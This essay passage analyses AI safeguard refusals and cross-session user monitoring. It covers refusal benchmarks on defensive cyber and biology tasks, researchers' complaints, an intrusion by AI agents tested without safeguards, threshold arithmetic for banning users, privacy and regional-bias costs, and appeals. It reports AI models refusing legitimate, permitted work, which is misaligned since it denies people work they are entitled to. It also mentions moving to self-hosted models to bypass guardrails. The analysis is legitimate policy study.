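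In July, intruders got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), and ran it on their own machines. They still finished in hours work that usually takes days, but Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing with their safeguards removed, so the safeguards blocked only the defenders.

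Hugging Face said this wasn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Cross-session monitoring might have helped, because an account with a long record of routine work at Hugging Face is unlikely to belong to an intruder. It could also have made things worse, because any system that adds up suspicious messages would score thousands of attack commands in one weekend as high risk.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* measured how often such refusals happen, using 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a national competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, and 43.8% of those about hardening a system (fixing weaknesses before an attacker can use them). The models refused requests more often when they mentioned authorisation (21.8%, compared with 11.6% of the rest). When the researchers removed those mentions, the refusal rate for the same requests fell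 to 13.7%.

Current models may do better, but professionals are still complaining. In July, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reported that even verified experts could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. It found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards blocked the fix. Applying for an exemption would have meant sending in an identity document, waiting several working days and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

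Biologists have similar complaints. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes how its writer, responding to a call from Nigeria's government for Lassa fever vaccines, ran into safeguards while asking chatbots for guidance. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, comes from an academic who had subscribed for about three years and used ChatGPT for genomics and teaching. The academic got a warning with an invitation to apply for trusted access, asked for only the permitted part of the answer, and got the same warning again. Stories like these can't show how common the problem is, because people whose questions went through don't write posts about it.

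Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks based on published research, such as designing proteins that bind to cobra venom, a step towards an antivenom. They also included 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. One task is to find a way to produce the protein described in a file, and that protein is a toxin. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden hazards, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often. Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model could reason about the task.

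On this test, a refusal was therefore slight evidence that the task was legitimate. Its likelihood ratio as a warning was below 1, and no threshold can make such a signal useful. The test was hard because the hazardous tasks were worded to avoid suspicious terms, while the routine ones were full of them. But a careful attacker would avoid those terms too, which is another reason not to rate accounts by counting refusals.

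There is also little agreement about where the line should be. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The companies must disagree about how much harm each of the two errors does, or have filters of very different quality, and probably both. Some of the extra refusals had no benefit. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at telling benign prompts from dual-use ones, and no better at catching the dual-use ones.

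Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and concluded that a model can refuse more requests in high-risk areas of biology without refusing more ordinary questions. If a company's filter confuses the two, improving the filter is likely to do more good than moving the threshold.

### What a catastrophe does to the formula

One could argue that frustrating a few biologists with false alarms matters little compared with a pandemic. OpenAI's scenarios for the worst cyber misuse include sabotage of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. With losses that large, the threshold for raising an alarm falls almost to zero.

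Suppose a biological attack would kill 10 million people, and we value preventing each death at $10 million. The total loss is $100 trillion. Suppose also that a plotter who uses the chatbot has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, and that a ban would halve it. Then *B* is $500 billion. If a wrongful ban costs a harmless user $1,000, the threshold is about 1 in 500 million.

If one user in 10 million is a plotter, as assumed earlier, even a user the monitor didn't flag has about a 1 in 99 million chance of being one, which is above that threshold. The formula therefore implies that the company should ban all 1.2 billion of its users.

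Something has gone wrong, and part of it is the inputs. Nobody knows how likely a plotter is to succeed or how much a ban would help. Here is the same calculation with other guesses:

| Chance that the plotter succeeds | Share of that chance a ban removes | B | Threshold | Whom the company should ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | $500 billion | 1 in 500 million | Everyone |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | $10 billion | 1 in 10 million | All 12 million flagged users |
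| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | Nobody, on the strength of a flag alone |

None of these guesses is absurd, yet between them they support every possible policy. Other fields have the same problem. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy for breast cancer, notes that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications. But a radiotherapist's guess is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 50,000, as a guess about bioterrorism could be.

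Displacement affects the second column, because a banned attacker can use another model. Bianco writes that unnamed state-sponsored groups banned from leading models moved to models they ran themselves, and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a ban now reduces an attacker's chance of success much less than it would have a year or two ago. It still helps somewhat, since a weaker model makes more mistakes and not everyone can set one up. The company can also lose sight of a user it bans, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

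The $1,000 figure is also doubtful, because some harmless users are trying to prevent the same catastrophe. If wrongly banning a vaccine laboratory raised the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by one in a billion, the expected loss would be $100,000. A huge loss can therefore raise *C* as well as *B*, and it raises *C* most for users whom a biology monitor is especially likely to flag.

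Human reviewers could not keep up with the accounts flagged at such a low threshold. A hundred people spending ten minutes on each account could check 24,000 a week, so 12 million flags would take them nearly ten years. In practice, the threshold for review would be the score of the 24,000th most worrying account that week. Setting the alarm any lower would only lengthen the queue, and a real attacker might be among the accounts still waiting for review.

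For biology, I think a possible catastrophe justifies measures that burden each harmless person only slightly, such as refusing the few most dangerous requests from everyone who isn't vetted. It doesn't justify severe measures against individuals on weak evidence.

### The people the monitor never flags

So far *C* has covered only people the monitor flags. But cross-session monitoring requires keeping some record of everyone monitored, which puts even people who are never flagged at risk. Thieves might steal the records, a court might demand them, or a curious employee might read them.

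Decision curve analysis can include this by subtracting a "test harm" from the net benefit. Vickers and colleagues describe asking how many people you would put through a *perfect* test to find one true case. The test harm is one divided by that number. Suppose we would accept notes on the lawful questions of at most a million people to find one attacker, which makes the test harm 1 in 1 million. Even a perfect monitor can't have a net benefit above the base rate, which was assumed to be 1 in 100,000 for cyber and 1 in 10 million for biology. On those numbers, a good enough cyber monitor could justify the loss of privacy, but no biology monitor that kept notes on everybody could.

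The company could fix this by keeping notes on fewer people. If one user in 1,000 asks about dangerous pathogens, and all the plotters are among them, then 1 in 10,000 people in that group is a plotter. Someone who thinks a pandemic would be bad enough might accept notes on 100 million people per attacker. That is another guess about values, and it seems wrong for a company to make it without telling its users.

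Being watched can cost security researchers money. InternetUA reports that a previously unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that Crowdfense, a security company, looks for flaws only on its own systems so the details never leave them. Hugging Face was glad that using GLM-5.2 kept the stolen credentials in its log from going to an outside company. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes other vendors moving to self-hosted models because of refusals.

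Nobody seems to have measured how much lawful research people drop because they expect to be watched. The moves to private models suggest that some of this research continues where AI companies can't see it. That is fine for the researchers, but the monitor then has fewer examples of honest security work, which it needs to recognise other honest researchers.

### Whose mistakes are they?

False alarms are more likely for honest researchers in some countries than in others. In each of the five biological cases Anthropic published, it suspected that the researchers had links to a government or military in a country where it bars use, or had hidden who and where they were, or both, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. An honest virologist at a state university in China could easily match both descriptions, because she works for the government and can reach Claude only by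 disguising her location. An American doing the same experiments at a federal laboratory would match neither. OpenAI is also taking steps to restrict its trusted cyber access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions".

Affiliation can be evidence of risk, and a company would be foolish to ignore a link to a known weapons programme. But if a monitor relies heavily on nationality, most of its mistakes will be about people flagged for something they can't change. The company could at least measure and publish false-alarm rates for each region and type of institution.

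Suicide prediction has a similar problem. A study by Coley and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2021), suggests that prediction models may be less accurate for Black and American Indian patients. The models rely on health records, which are less informative about people who have had less access to care. A chatbot monitor wouldn't need health records, but its developers could easily make a similar mistake if they tested it mostly on fluent English speakers.

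### Seeing and contesting a flag

A good appeal process is fairer and lets a company set its alarm lower. Suppose a wrongful restriction normally lasts 90 days and the threshold for imposing it is 10%. If harmless users could get it lifted in three days, *C* would fall to a thirtieth of its value, and the threshold would fall to about 0.4%. The company could restrict far more suspicious accounts while doing no more harm to each innocent person. Some attackers would also win their appeals, which would lower *B* and make the real gain smaller.

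A user can't appeal against a restriction she doesn't know about. OpenAI lets people contest bans, but it hasn't said whether it tells them about a higher-risk rating. But telling an attacker exactly which message set off the alarm would help him avoid it next time. Privacy can also limit what users are told. OpenAI says it can't always explain in detail why its separate monitor of the model's own behaviour stopped a task, because it has committed not to keep some customers' data.

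But a company can tell a user most of what she needs to know without revealing what triggered the restriction. It could say, "We have limited cyber help on this account until 1 March, and here is how to ask a person to look at it." That gives a criminal very little, since he will already have noticed the refusals. A defender learns that her prompt isn't the problem and that she should keep another model ready in case somebody attacks her network before March.
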